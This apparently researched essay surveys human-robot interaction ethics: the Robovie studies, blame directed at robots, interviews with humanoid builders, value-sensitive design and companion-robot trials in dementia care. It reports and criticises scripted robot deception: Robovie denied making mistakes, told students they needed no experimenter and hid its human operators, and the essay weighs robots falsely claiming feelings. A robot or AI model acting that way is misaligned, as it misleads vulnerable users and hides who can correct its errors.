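|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% | 79% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn | 70% | 93% | 57% | 73% |
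| Robovie should be paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

For comparison, 98% of the children said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and all said a broom could go in. To pass a stricter test of moral reasoning, a child had to object to the act, object to it even in a country where it was customary, and give fairness or welfare as the reason. Of the children, 31% passed when asked about Robovie and 74% passed when asked about a person.

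The children had no single view of what Robovie was. Only 11% said that a person could not sell it. But in a story where aliens found Robovie on an Earth without humans, 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell such robots, and 79% said it would be wrong to crush them. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 38% would not choose between yes and no, and one child called it "half living, half not".

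Only 3% of the children said anything beyond a minimal remark while the experimenter was putting Robovie away, although more than half later called the act wrong. They may have been reluctant to challenge an adult in a laboratory. Earlier in the session, when Robovie complimented each child on "orange" shoes that were not orange, 58% also let the mistake pass. When the interviewer asked these children why, 37% said that they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. This result may be more useful to designers than the findings about closets, because it suggests that a human-like manner can discourage people from correcting a machine's errors. An elderly woman who is too polite to correct a robot about her pills, for example, could come to harm.

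One objection to both studies is that people only play along with robots, as an audience plays along with actors. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children kept to their views throughout a long interview, even when the interviewer challenged them. They also cite an experiment in which a researcher asked children whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Children admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog, but those who credited the dinosaur with social and moral qualities did not say they were pretending.

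### The people at the controls

In both studies, hidden operators in another room controlled Robovie's speech and movement, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz". The researchers used it partly to give every participant nearly the same session, and partly to make Robovie behave in ways that no autonomous robot of the time could. The deception worked on most of the children. When the interviewer said that another child had suspected a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% said the other child was wrong.

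Because operators made Robovie talk, participants who credited it with thought were partly responding to a real person's understanding of what they had said. The findings therefore predict how people would respond to robots that could talk as well as Robovie did with its operators, and apply less to the robots people could buy in 2012. Robots run by language models have since come much closer to what the operators simulated.

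Another problem with the prize study is that Robovie had not decided anything, because the researchers had fixed the score at five before the student walked in. Those who blamed the robot were, at least in part, blaming something that had no say in the score, while the people who had set it were out of sight. A company could produce the same result without meaning to, by letting a robot announce decisions that its staff had made.

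Gary tested how people judge Robovie when they know about its operator. In one experiment, 80 adults watched a four-minute video of Robovie working on a design with a man. Half had read that the robot generated its own behaviour, and half that a person controlled it remotely. The first group attributed significantly more agency (roughly, a mind that forms its own aims) to Robovie, which fully accounted for the extra credit they gave it for the design. In another experiment, 48 adults judged whether leaving Robovie's name off an award or a presentation would be unfair to it. They were more willing to see unfairness if they believed the robot acted by itself, even though they said it could not experience unfairness.

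These experiments measured credit and fairness, so they do not prove that students who knew about the operator would have blamed Robovie less. It seems likely, though, since blame also depends on seeing an agent behind the act. In Gary's largest experiment, 240 adults learned which of Robovie's behaviors (speech, movement and gaze) it generated by itself. Only self-generated speech made a significant difference to how much agency people saw. Humanoids have arms and legs for practical reasons, so a developer who wants people to expect less of the machine may achieve more by changing its voice and conversation than its body.

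### Where the effect shrinks

Later experiments have produced mixed results. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) studied a robot that admitted its wrongdoing, either with or without emotion. Some people who watched it online were willing to punish it, but participants in the laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish it. The admission may explain part of the contrast with Robovie, which insisted that it never made mistakes, but this is only a guess because the two studies differ in so many other ways.

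A human-like appearance does not always increase blame either. In an older study, people played a game with partners shown on a screen and could praise or punish them. The players treated machine-like robots much as they treated a human or a computer, but they praised the most human-like and animal-like robots more and punished them less. Hardly any of the players believed they were really playing with a robot, which limits what the result can show.

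People's beliefs about what goes on inside a machine seem to affect blame more than its looks do. Lopez-Mobilia (2015) showed children a humanoid, "Robbie the Robot", knocking down a block tower that another child was supposedly saving for later. The children held Robbie more accountable when it seemed to act by itself, but only because this made the act look intentional. In experiments with adults, participants likewise saw more agency in "robots" than in "machines", blamed them more for the same harms, and blamed a sophisticated military robot more than a simple one for a civilian's death. Many people mean such attributions literally. When researchers let them say that an artificial system merely "knew" what it was doing, in scare quotes, most insisted that it really knew. More recent work, such as *Who is responsible?* (2025), examines the role of social identity in blame for robot errors.

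The philosopher Markus Kneer and a colleague worry that people might shift blame from owners, users and designers to the machines, so that the humans answer for less. Time wrote in its report on the Robovie study that if robots are to blame, then essentially nobody is. In the experiments on robots and machines, however, participants blamed the people responsible for safe operation about equally whether the harm involved a robot or a machine, and whether the military robot was simple or sophisticated. Participants blamed the robot in addition to these people, not instead of them. But they had read about the people responsible, while the students in the Robovie study could not see the people responsible for Robovie, so users may keep blaming humans only as long as they know that humans are involved.

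### From expectations to a duty

None of this yet shows that designers owe users anything. The argument for a duty starts from how people form expectations of robots. In *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, Scheutz and Crowell argue that people treat robots differently from computers or cars because robots have bodies and act with some independence. Humans evolved in groups and learned to read intentions from faces, gestures and posture, often quickly and without deciding to. A designer who gives a robot such cues creates expectations that users did not choose and may not notice. Scheutz and Crowell ask whether a robot may exploit these expectations by pretending to have feelings. The question becomes pressing when lonely or confused people grow attached to a robot.

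In 2003 the roboticist Brian Duffy advised designers to balance form and function, so that a robot's appearance matches what it can do. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, gave a similar rule in July 2024, which TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks* repeated in August 2026. Brooks wrote that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is", and that people will not accept the robot unless it can do that much or slightly more. A humanoid with a face and hands leads people to expect far more than a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner does.

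Brooks's reason is practical, as Breazeal's was when she warned against false expectations. It becomes a moral reason when people act on the promise and get hurt. A man who leans on a humanoid because it looks strong enough to hold him is relying on an appearance its makers chose. They knew better than he did how much weight it could bear, and they could have made it look weaker or built it stronger. If they did neither, they share responsibility for his fall, even if the instructions warned him not to lean on it. Sullins based his case for a special duty on this same difference in knowledge, and the Robovie studies strengthen his case by showing that such misplaced trust is foreseeable.

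People who talk to a robot also expect it to answer for what it does, so matching its form to its abilities is not enough. Scheutz and Crowell write that neither the robots of their time nor those of the near future could be held accountable, because they lack the reflective self-awareness that accountability requires. Even if better engineering makes a humanoid as strong and skilled as it looks, the gap in accountability will remain. It may even widen as robots improve, since a more fluent robot looks more able to take the blame. So designers' duty also includes keeping a responsible person visible to those the robot affects.

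Robovie's script breached that duty by telling students who asked for the experimenter that they did not need one. A robot that hands out medicine, refuses entry or keeps a score should tell people who made the rule and how to reach someone who can reverse a mistake. It should not claim to be responsible. It should also tell users when a remote operator is steering it, since those who think it is acting by itself will misjudge its abilities and who is watching them.

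Kahn and colleagues saw a related difficulty in their design of the closet study. If a child's robot obeys every order, the child may learn to treat companions as servants, and the habit might carry over to other people. If the robot objects and appeals to its feelings, as Robovie did, its designers are making claims on its behalf that are probably false. The researchers wrote that they had no easy answer. But a robot can refuse an order without claiming to be hurt. It could truthfully tell the child that it is the other player's turn, or that a parent has set a limit.

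How much independence people want from a robot is also unclear. Scheutz and Crowell tested this in a simulated space mission, where a person and a robot had three minutes to find a spot from which to transmit data. In one version the robot always obeyed, while in the other it could put the search ahead of the person's orders if they hadn't found a spot after two minutes. The five participants' ratings showed no overall difference between the versions, but individuals preferred different ones. Five people are too few to settle the question, but the result suggests that one setting may not suit everyone in a household.

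### How far the evidence supports the duty

Familiarity may weaken the expectations the argument rests on. Kahn's participants met Robovie once, for about 15 minutes, in a university laboratory. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz call for research that goes beyond the "one-shot lab visit" and follows relationships over time. Some evidence that experience matters comes from a study of four- to seven-year-olds that Gary describes. Those who had used more smart technology saw robots as a separate category, with less of an inner life than a cat but much more intelligence than a calculator. The 15-year-olds in the closet study were also more sceptical than the younger children, but that study had no adult group, so it cannot show whether scepticism keeps growing with age.

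People who lived with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, provide better evidence about the long run. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 3,000 messages in online forums for AIBO owners. Owners treated the dog as a technology in three-quarters of the messages, but they also attributed mental states to it in 60% and treated it as a social being in 59%. They gave it any moral standing, which included holding it responsible or to blame, in only 12%. The study used forum messages rather than interviews, and owners who had lost interest presumably posted less. Still, the results suggest that people can keep treating a robot as company long after its novelty has worn off, without coming to see it as a moral agent. If so, designers' duty to match a robot's form to its abilities would remain important for years, while the risk of misdirected blame might fade sooner.

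A more basic objection is that blame does not prove fault. People can blame a robot for an accident that no engineer could have prevented, or fail to blame one whose makers were reckless. The students who met Robovie described their own reactions, and nobody asked them what its manufacturer owed them. Their answers support a duty only if we also assume that those who knowingly create an expectation must meet it or correct it, and no experiment supplies that moral premise. Most people would accept it between human beings. A company can reply that the premise covers only expectations created on purpose, and that it gave its robot a human shape so the robot could climb stairs. That reply works for a first model, but van de Poel's duty to redesign applies once customers keep misjudging the robot.

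The duty to keep a responsible person visible depends less on laboratory findings. Even if nobody blamed robots, people harmed by one would still need to know who could put things right, especially bystanders, who are not the maker's customers. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a robot works for the person in front of it, for the doctor or relative who bought it, or for the wider community. They imagine a home robot that plays its maker's jingle whenever someone touches it and looks happy. When a parent angrily pulls a child away from the robot, it offers the child a game and its warm lap. The child may be glad of the comfort, but the parent loses a chance to make peace, and the company gains some loyalty. Matching the robot's form to its abilities would not resolve this conflict, because the robot is doing what it appears able to do. The family would need to know who decided it should step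 in, and how to tell them to stop.

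## Interviews with 27 humanoid builders: whose values are built in

A family that wanted to know who decided how a robot should behave would have to look to the people who built it. Researchers have studied those people much less than they have studied users. In *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2016), Cheon and Su asked what humanoid builders value, how those values get into their robots, and whether designers should tell users about them.

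### The 27 life stories

Cheon and Su drew on an oral history published by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, an engineers' association. In it, more than 90 pioneers of robotics talk about their youth, their motives, the problems they met in research and the future of robots. Cheon and Su selected the 27 who had worked on at least one humanoid project. They reasoned that humanoids raise more ethical questions than other robots because these robots move among people in uncontrolled surroundings and their builders must decide how human to make them. Cheon and Su coded the interviews separately, compared their codes, and agreed on themes, which they then divided further.

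Seventeen of the 27 builders had not planned to become roboticists. Ten entered the field by accident, for instance because a supervisor had just won a robotics grant, and seven moved into it as their research widened. The other ten chose robotics while working in another field. Most were engineers recruited to a new project for one speciality, such as vision, gripping or control. One recalled a team that could not make decisions because every specialist said "My part is most important". Another had tried to work with psychologists but found no common goal.

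Many of the builders saw humanoids as a way to study people. Building a machine that walks, talks or recognises objects tests a theory of how humans do it, and one roboticist had turned to robots to understand intelligence by constructing it. This motive affects which values a robot can embody. A robot designed to test a theory of walking may embody the value of knowledge, but its purpose doesn't involve its future users.

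Cheon and Su found four values in the interviews: safety, reliability, transparency and human dignity. The roboticists discussed safety by far the most, and usually meant that the robot must not physically hurt the person next to it. They said very little else about ethics, which Cheon and Su say may be their key finding.

### What the silence can show

Cheon and Su acknowledge that an oral history is a poor place to look for ethics because it may pass over people's personal motives and philosophies. A roboticist who had argued about dignity for years might not mention it when asked how he got his first job. The interviewees did talk about safety, which shows that the format did not exclude values completely. But safety is also a technical requirement, so it would come up in almost any engineer's account of a machine.

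The archive also held more than 60 interviews with pioneers outside the humanoid group. If those people said equally little about ethics, the humanoid builders' silence would be typical of oral histories or of engineers in general. Cheon and Su did not make this comparison or count how many of the 27 mentioned each value. They had also planned to examine how builders' values show up in the features of their robots, but they never traced a value from one person's story to a particular machine.

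The caveat therefore weakens the result a good deal. The pioneers brought up physical safety and not much else when they described their careers, but this doesn't prove that they lacked other values or kept them out of their work. The finding should still worry anyone who expects humanoids to embody dignity or trust, because makers who never name a value are unlikely to design for it or check whether they succeeded.

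### Builders in 2025 and 2026

Watching builders at work avoids some of the problems of relying on their memories. In *The fabrication of humanoid robots*, Kalthoff and Link (2025) report on 13 interviews and 12 weeks of fieldwork in three German robotics laboratories. The roboticists relied on science and, above all, on common sense about what people are like. They treated origin, gender, religion and ethnicity as irrelevant and designed for human beings in general. In experiments, one group programmed ready-made robots to open a cabinet door and, by imitating the path of a human arm, a door in a wall.

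Ignoring differences between people probably does no harm when a robot opens a cabinet, but it could matter more when the robot hands someone a cup. A movement copied from a tall young engineer may be too high and too fast for a woman in a wheelchair, even though nobody intended to disadvantage her.

Landuyt's (2026) master's thesis at Delft, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, offers an explanation for the gap between good intentions and finished robots. Landuyt worked inside a company that develops care robots and interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers, who interpreted the same care values differently. Landuyt argues that engineers have the will to act on such values but lack the skill, meaning practical tools for turning a word like "respect" into a technical requirement. For example, to program a robot to move respectfully along a corridor, engineers have to express respect as distances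 and speeds. This lack of tools might also explain why the pioneers talked about safety so much more than dignity, since engineers know how to specify a maximum force but have no comparable way to specify a limit on humiliation.

Engineers may also have less say over a robot than its users think. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay based on a year inside a robotics laboratory, describes even veterans as "hoping something would work", under pressure from funders and institutions. In one public demonstration it recounts, a speaker asked a humanoid for a hug and got one, but a hidden operator was controlling its every movement through a headset. Interviews with the engineers would reveal little about the values behind that demonstration unless they also covered the people who wanted it staged.

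Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Humanoids* that humanoid development is moving from academic laboratories to industry, and that it largely leaves out questions about how people will perceive, trust or work with the robots. Typical demonstrations show robots boxing or moving goods in warehouses. This is a position paper without interviews, but its lead author works at a robot manufacturer, PAL Robotics. If the shift is as large as Lemaignan and colleagues believe, the 27 pioneers are no longer a good guide to the people who decide what humanoids are for. The German laboratories and Landuyt's company do not represent the Chinese manufacturers that now dominate the market. Interviews with those manufacturers' designers and product managers would now be more useful than further interviews with professors.

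### Three proposals from Cheon and Su

Cheon and Su link their proposals to the conceptual, empirical and technical investigations of value sensitive design. In the conceptual investigation, they want roboticists to look beyond engineering values. Researchers would ask builders what they mean by dignity or trust and add any values that are missing. This is sensible, but Landuyt's interviews suggest that someone should ask caregivers the same questions, because the team may otherwise agree on a word and still build the wrong thing.

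Cheon and Su also want the definition of a robot to include cultural and spiritual meanings, such as mind and emotion. The pioneers mostly defined robots by autonomy, control and mobility, and Cheon and Su think that seeing a robot only as a machine makes it harder to build human values into it. One roboticist said that most Japanese people accept the idea of *kokoro*, roughly heart or mind, in artificial things, but that the idea is very hard to introduce in America and Europe.

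This proposal is the least convincing of the three. Cheon and Su want a united definition so that evaluators can judge whether a robot realises its intended values, but their own evidence shows that the meanings differ between cultures. A company that defines its product as having a mind would also encourage the false expectations Breazeal warned about. Another roboticist in the archive made the more useful point that people expect far more of a machine called a "humanoid" than they would if it were called a "tree-structured robot", which would be just as accurate. Designers can study what a robot means to the people who will live with it without writing those meanings into a definition.

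Finally, Cheon and Su recommend participatory design, in which users share in design decisions as equals. They would include unusual participants such as children, lawyers and judges. Lawyers already work out who is liable when machinery injures someone. The suggestion to include children draws on a roboticist's observation that adults try to make a robot fail to show that they are better than it, while children find out what it can't do and adapt the game to avoid that.

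That adaptability could mislead designers, however. If a child keeps covering for a robot, as the children who met Robovie did when they let its mistake about their shoes pass, the robot will seem more capable than it is. Designers would need to record what children avoid as well as what they enjoy.

Cheon and Su did not test any of these proposals. Researchers did bring in new people for two later projects, asking potential users to design a robot in one and ethicists to revise a list of values in the other.

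### Nine people design a talking robot

Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, invited nine adults aged 18 to 40 to a laboratory in Gothenburg for three sessions each over two weeks. "Design justice" means examining who takes part in design, who is left out and who benefits, so Markelius deliberately included two indigenous, three queer and two disabled people. All nine participants worked with Furhat, a robot head and torso with a projected face, whose speech came from the language model GPT-3.5. In the first session, they chose among 27 faces and set the robot's voice, name, gender and warmth. Later they designed its terms of service and their relationship with it. They talked with the robot in every session, and Markelius interviewed them at the end.

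Six of the nine participants reported some emotional disruption. One felt betrayed because the robot said it had other friends and would not talk about them. An autistic participant found its constant eye contact uncomfortable. It kept talking over one woman, which reminded her of how often people interrupt women. When the robot spoke Swahili, its facial expressions seemed random. Presumably nobody designed it to do any of this, and engineers testing it in English could easily have missed most of it.

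The nine participants wanted very different robots, including a study tool, a personal assistant, a motivation coach, a pet, a "spirit animal" and a pretend relative. Six ranked transparency above human-likeness, while two preferred human-likeness. All nine worried about what would happen to their data. Six still wanted the robot to collect data so that it could adapt to them, and participants generally thought the data should stay on the device, out of the company's reach.

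The study also shows that users may get to design only a small part of a robot. One participant wanted to discuss feminism, anarchism and growing up queer in the Mormon church, but ran into the language model's restrictions. This participant saw the model's political correctness as a particular set of values presented as neutral. Two others asked who should decide which values a robot may express, and said the choice should not rest with a single group or follow financial interests. The participants could make the robot warmer with a slider, but they could not change the restrictions, which came with a model that neither they nor Markelius had built.

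Markelius studied nine people in one Swedish city and does not claim that they represent anyone else. They met the robot in a laboratory, where it had no fixed purpose, and some found abstract matters such as terms of service hard to discuss. The study is good evidence that certain problems exist, but it can't show how common they are.

### The HRI Value Compass

For *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) searched four databases for work on social robots in healthcare, education and homes, and narrowed 2,079 results to 43 papers, 24 of them on healthcare. They drew a first list of values from these papers and took it to six experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology. The experts replaced "honour" with "dignity", and "equality" with "equity" because fair treatment may mean treating people differently. They also separated agency, which here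 means physical freedom to act, from autonomy, the freedom to think and decide without outside influence.

The final list has 26 topics under eight values:

| Value | Hopes | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Independence from helpers; control over the robot | Physical dependence on the robot |
| Connectedness | Company; help in meeting other people | Replacement of human contact |
| Privacy | Access to one's own data; openness about monitoring | Bystanders' lack of consent; intrusion into private spaces; profiling |
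| Autonomy | None listed | Emotional attachment; manipulation |
| Equity | Fair treatment; a person who answers for the robot | Bias against groups; poor fit with individuals |
| Dignity | Openness about being a machine | Trickery; humiliation at getting a robot instead of a person |
| Virtue | A good example | Unkindness that spreads to dealings with people |
| Welfare | Education; freedom from judgement; safety; wellbeing | None listed |

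Abbo and colleagues turned the list into a website, the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass. Researchers describe who will use their robot, where and why, and the site then takes them through the topics with questions and references. In a pilot study, 46 people signed up and 20 finished, half of them bachelor's or master's students. They took 70 minutes on average to analyse two fictional scenarios and answer the questionnaires. On a five-point scale, they gave 4.1 to the statement that the tool made them consider parts of a scenario they had overlooked, but only 2.9 to the statement that they would use it in future. Nobody did the task without the tool, so the pilot can't show whether it helps people find more values.

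The pioneers put safety first. The Compass covers far more topics than they did, but safety is only one of its 26 and appears only as a hope. Abbo and colleagues suggest that researchers may not have considered social robots capable enough to be dangerous. But their review left out service robots and devices that give physical assistance, so it offers little evidence about a humanoid that carries hot soup. Lemaignan and colleagues count falls and loss of balance among the dominant risks of humanoids, so anyone using the Compass for a humanoid would have to add these risks.

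The Compass is a checklist that a developer can apply in an afternoon. However, it comes from authors in North America and Western Europe and from European experts, and no patient, child or care worker helped to revise it. Markelius's participants could report how it felt when a robot stared at them, which a list of values would hardly have predicted. A developer could use the Compass to plan a design and then watch people like Markelius's participants try it.

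### Should designers disclose their values?

Cheon and Su ask whether designers should make their values plain to users, and suggest that openness could make humanoids more trustworthy and help the public accept them. Acceptance is a weak moral reason for openness, because an honest account might rightly put some people off. The difference in knowledge that Sullins and the Robovie studies brought out is a better reason. Designers know what a robot will put first when two values conflict, while the person who lives with it usually can't tell until the conflict arises. Before an elderly woman accepts a robot, she should learn that it will tell her daughter about every refused pill.

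Lemaignan and colleagues support part of this. They want designers to be explicit about a robot's limits, its uncertainties and the boundaries of its control, so that people know when it deserves their trust. Disclosing the robot's values would also tell people whose interests it serves.

One problem is that builders may not know their own values. Cheon and Su cite the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who found that robot scientists were often unaware of how their personal difficulties had shaped their machines. Another problem is that a company can announce its commitment to dignity without giving anything up, whatever its robot does.

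Both difficulties count against publishing lists of lofty values. They are much less serious if designers disclose specific choices, such as what the robot does after a refusal, who receives its messages, and which company's language model determines what it will discuss. Builders can report these choices without introspection, and outsiders can check them. If the values came with a model bought from another company, the robot's maker should say so.

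Disclosure can also spoil the illusion of talking to someone, which some users enjoy. Markelius confirmed that this happens when a robot says in mid-conversation that it is a language model without feelings. One participant thought human-likeness might matter more in a conversation partner and transparency more in an assistant. A clear statement at the time of purchase would not interrupt the conversation, but a visiting nurse or a grandchild would not see it. The robot would have to answer such bystanders truthfully when they ask.

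### Why consultation does not settle which values are right

A company that consults everyone and publishes everything may still build in the wrong values, because people can want things they should not get. Three of Markelius's participants chose a female face because they found it attractive, and participants recognised an ethical flaw in picking whatever looked best. Three, including one of those who chose a female face, were reluctant to set traits such as gender and race at all because they feared reinforcing stereotypes.

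People may also tolerate violations of things that deserve protection. In *From labs to living rooms*, participants judged a humanoid's actions in 30 scenarios that violated privacy, freedom or norms to varying degrees. They were most tolerant of actions that limited freedom and least tolerant of those that broke norms. A designer who simply followed these answers would give norms the most weight and people's freedom the least.

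Landuyt had 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compare robot behaviours, and judgements of the same behaviour differed between care settings. Landuyt concludes that value sensitive design provides a method but no moral content of its own.

Abbo and colleagues take their definition of value from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. To call something good, on this definition, is to say it has other properties that give people reasons to act in certain ways towards it. On this view, a majority can't make a value right, but consulting people can uncover reasons that designers would otherwise miss. The autistic participant's discomfort is a reason to change the robot's gaze even if the other eight liked it. Someone's taste for a pretty face is a much weaker reason to give the robot one, and it has to be weighed against the harm that stereotypes do.

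The designers must still weigh these reasons, and they can't pass responsibility to the people they consulted. Markelius warns that co-design makes it less clear who answers for a robot's harms. A company decides which robot personalities its customers can choose from, even if it says the choice was theirs.

Some people consulted will not want the robot at all. One participant in the community workshops behind *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) questioned whether anyone should use human-like robots for something as intimate as mental wellbeing. Making the robots look less human would not fully address this concern, since people anthropomorphize plainer machines too. The paper argues that sceptics should at least be free to refuse the robot without losing access to mental health services. That protects a client who can see a human counsellor instead, but it is much harder to offer the same choice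 to a care home resident who objects to a robot that serves the whole corridor.

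## Companion robots in dementia care: the duty not to deceive

Consultation and disclosure work best with people who can follow an explanation and remember it. Many care home residents have dementia and cannot do either for long. The companion robots that homes give them are meant to seem like creatures that notice and respond to them. Critics call this deception. Whether it wrongs the residents depends partly on how much good the robots do, and partly on whether that good requires residents to believe something false about the robots.

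A woman with dementia returns to her care home after three days in hospital, and a humanoid in the lounge greets her. Its designers could have it say "Welcome back" or "I missed you". Many people would find the second greeting kinder, but it is untrue, because the robot felt nothing while she was away.

### Trials of Paro, the robot seal

Paro looks like a baby harp seal with white fur and weighs about as much as a newborn. Its sensors register touch, sound, light and posture. When someone strokes it or speaks to it, it moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and squeals. It is not human-like, but researchers have studied it with dementia patients more than any other robot pet. Many of the early trials were small. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists one with nine people in each group and another with 17.

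Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, ran a far larger trial, with 415 residents of 28 care homes in Queensland. They randomised whole homes so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seal. In nine homes, 138 residents had Paro for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 residents had the same seal with its robotic features switched off. The 137 residents of the other nine homes received usual care. An assistant handed over the seal, left, and came back to collect it, so that any benefit would come from the seal rather than a helper. Coders then used video recordings to time how long each resident looked at the seal, talked, or showed pleasure or agitation.

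The table gives the main results as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Outcome | Paro against switched-off Paro | Paro against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | Not applicable |
| Talking to or about the seal | 0.29 more | Not applicable |
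| Pleasure | No significant difference | 0.20 more |
| Agitation on video | No significant difference | 0.12 less |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Paro held residents' attention much better than the switched-off seal did, but it did not make them significantly happier or calmer. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may work well where money is short.

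Part of the effect was novelty. In week-by-week comparisons, Paro's advantage in pleasure over usual care fell from 0.78 in week 1 to 0.60 in week 5 and 0.35 in week 10. Five weeks after the sessions ended, it had disappeared. Paro also gave more pleasure than the switched-off seal in week 1, but not significantly more in weeks 5 or 10. A few residents became angry, for example because Paro interrupted what they were doing or the assistant took it away.

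Benefits can justify an illusion only if the illusion produces them. In this trial, the seal's lifelike responses drew attention and, at first, gave some extra pleasure. However, the trial does not cleanly test deception, because a switched-off seal still looks like an animal and some residents may have taken it for one. Moyle and colleagues measured residents' behaviour but not their beliefs. Residents scored an average of about 7 on a 30-point test of cognition, so many probably could not have explained what they thought the seal was.

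Smaller trials are also mixed. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* describes one with 43 residents who had both dementia and chronic pain. Observers saw less pain in residents who had Paro, and these residents took less as-needed medication. Staff ratings of pain did not differ between groups, nor did agitation, anxiety or depression. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, 85 people in six facilities had Paro either once or three times a week for a month. The burden on carers fell significantly in the three-times-a-week group, but the improvement in residents' symptoms was not significant. Every group had the robot, so the trial cannot show how Paro compares with no robot. But carers may gain more from Paro than the residents who believe the seal is real, which is awkward for defenders of the illusion.

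### Human-like companions

There is less evidence on human-like robots. In *Social robots in advanced dementia*, Valentí Soler, Agüera-Ortiz and colleagues (2015) compared Paro with NAO, a 58-centimetre humanoid that walks, dances and speaks recorded phrases. They randomised the living units of a Madrid nursing home, so that 30 residents had therapy sessions with NAO, 33 with Paro and 38 with the therapists' ordinary tools. Sessions ran twice a week for three months, and a therapist used a handheld device to move NAO through its script.

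Apathy fell in both robot groups compared with ordinary therapy, and the team found no significant difference between the humanoid NAO and the seal. Delusions worsened in the NAO group, which would worry anyone who fears that talking robots confuse people. But the team made many comparisons without correcting for chance, and warns that some of its results may be false positives. These could include both the worsening of delusions and the fall in apathy.

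The next year, the team compared Paro with a trained dog and with ordinary therapy in 110 residents. Quality of life got slightly worse in the Paro group and improved with ordinary therapy. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a review of randomised trials, lists this result as a gain for Paro, apparently by mistake, since a higher score on the study's questionnaire means a worse quality of life.

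Lim and Oh (2025), in *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, report a larger benefit. In two Korean day centres, 33 people with mild to moderate dementia attended twelve 50-minute sessions with a social robot called PIO. Their cognitive scores rose by 3.9 points, compared with 0.1 for 33 people who received usual care. But usual care did not include twelve extra sessions of organised activity, so the robot may account for only part of the gain. Loneliness matters more to the dispute over deception than cognition does, and Lavin, Lesage and colleagues (2022), in *Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness*, describe a planned pilot trial that would measure a humanoid robot's effect on it.

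Trials of Paro, the robotic seal, can show how much lifelike movement adds to a soft object and how quickly the novelty wears off. They can't show what happens when a robot makes claims, because Paro doesn't speak. Its squeal may suggest contentment, but it can't say that it waited by the door or hopes a resident will stay. NAO could talk, but its scripts led residents through exercises with flash cards, music and movement. None of these trials tested whether hearing a robot say "I missed you" comforts someone with dementia, confuses her, or makes her reluctant to leave it.

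### The charge of deception

*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) makes the best-known case against companion robots in aged care. They argue that a robot cannot care about anyone, because real concern requires sharing human frailties and understanding, for instance, why someone is crying. A person who feels cared for by a robot must therefore be mistaken, consciously or not. If the robot succeeds as a companion only because of that mistake, whoever puts it in the role intends to deceive.

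Sparrow and Sparrow give two reasons why this deception is wrong even when the person is happy. The less important is that people have a duty to see the world as it is. The more important is that most people want to be loved, not just to believe they are. They compare robot companionship to the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives its user a convincing experience of a better life. Most people would refuse to be plugged in permanently, because they want their friends and achievements to be real. A robot that makes someone feel loved does not fulfill her wish to be loved, and its makers treat her as an object to manage, even if they mean well.

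On this view, the humanoid should not say "I missed you". The greeting comforts the woman only if she at least partly believes that the robot missed her.

The lesser reason is weak in dementia care, because it makes little sense to hold people to a duty that their illness prevents them from meeting. The other reason is stronger here. A woman who has wanted all her life to be loved doesn't obviously lose that interest when she can no longer tell whether she is. But her present contentment matters too, and the argument gives no way to weigh it against a wish she may no longer remember having.

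The weakest step in Sparrow and Sparrow's argument is the claim that robots can bring lasting comfort only by deluding people. They accept that someone might enjoy a robot without any illusions about it, but compare this to enjoying the view from a window. Once the novelty had faded, residents in the Queensland trial seem to have got about as much pleasure from a motionless robot seal as from a moving one, perhaps because they liked holding something soft.

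Sparrow and Sparrow also worry about staffing, whether or not the robots deceive anyone. They expect managers to replace staff with robots, whatever the designers intend, because staff make up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian homes that provide a high level of care. Moyle and colleagues likewise say that Paro should not replace staff time, and recommend it for periods when staff are busy elsewhere. A false greeting could make the replacement easier to excuse, because if the robot "misses" the woman, her family may feel that she has company.

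### Deception without a deceiver

Amanda and Noel Sharkey take a less absolute view in *Granny and the robots*. They list deception among six ethical concerns about robots in elder care, and connect it with infantilisation, or treating adults like children. But they also argue that it is too simple to call companion robots unethical because they deceive, since the benefits may not depend on deception. In one care home, residents talked more to each other when they had Paro, and a quiet 75-year-old woman became more cheerful and talkative. An 84-year-old man began to talk much more with his children after he got the robot dog AIBO. The robots gave these people something to talk about, and could do so even if nobody thought they were alive.

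Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot can deceive people even if nobody meant it to, because deception depends on the person's false belief. A company therefore cannot escape the charge by pointing to its good intentions. But Sharkey and Sharkey hold that such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, so a harmless illusion may be acceptable.

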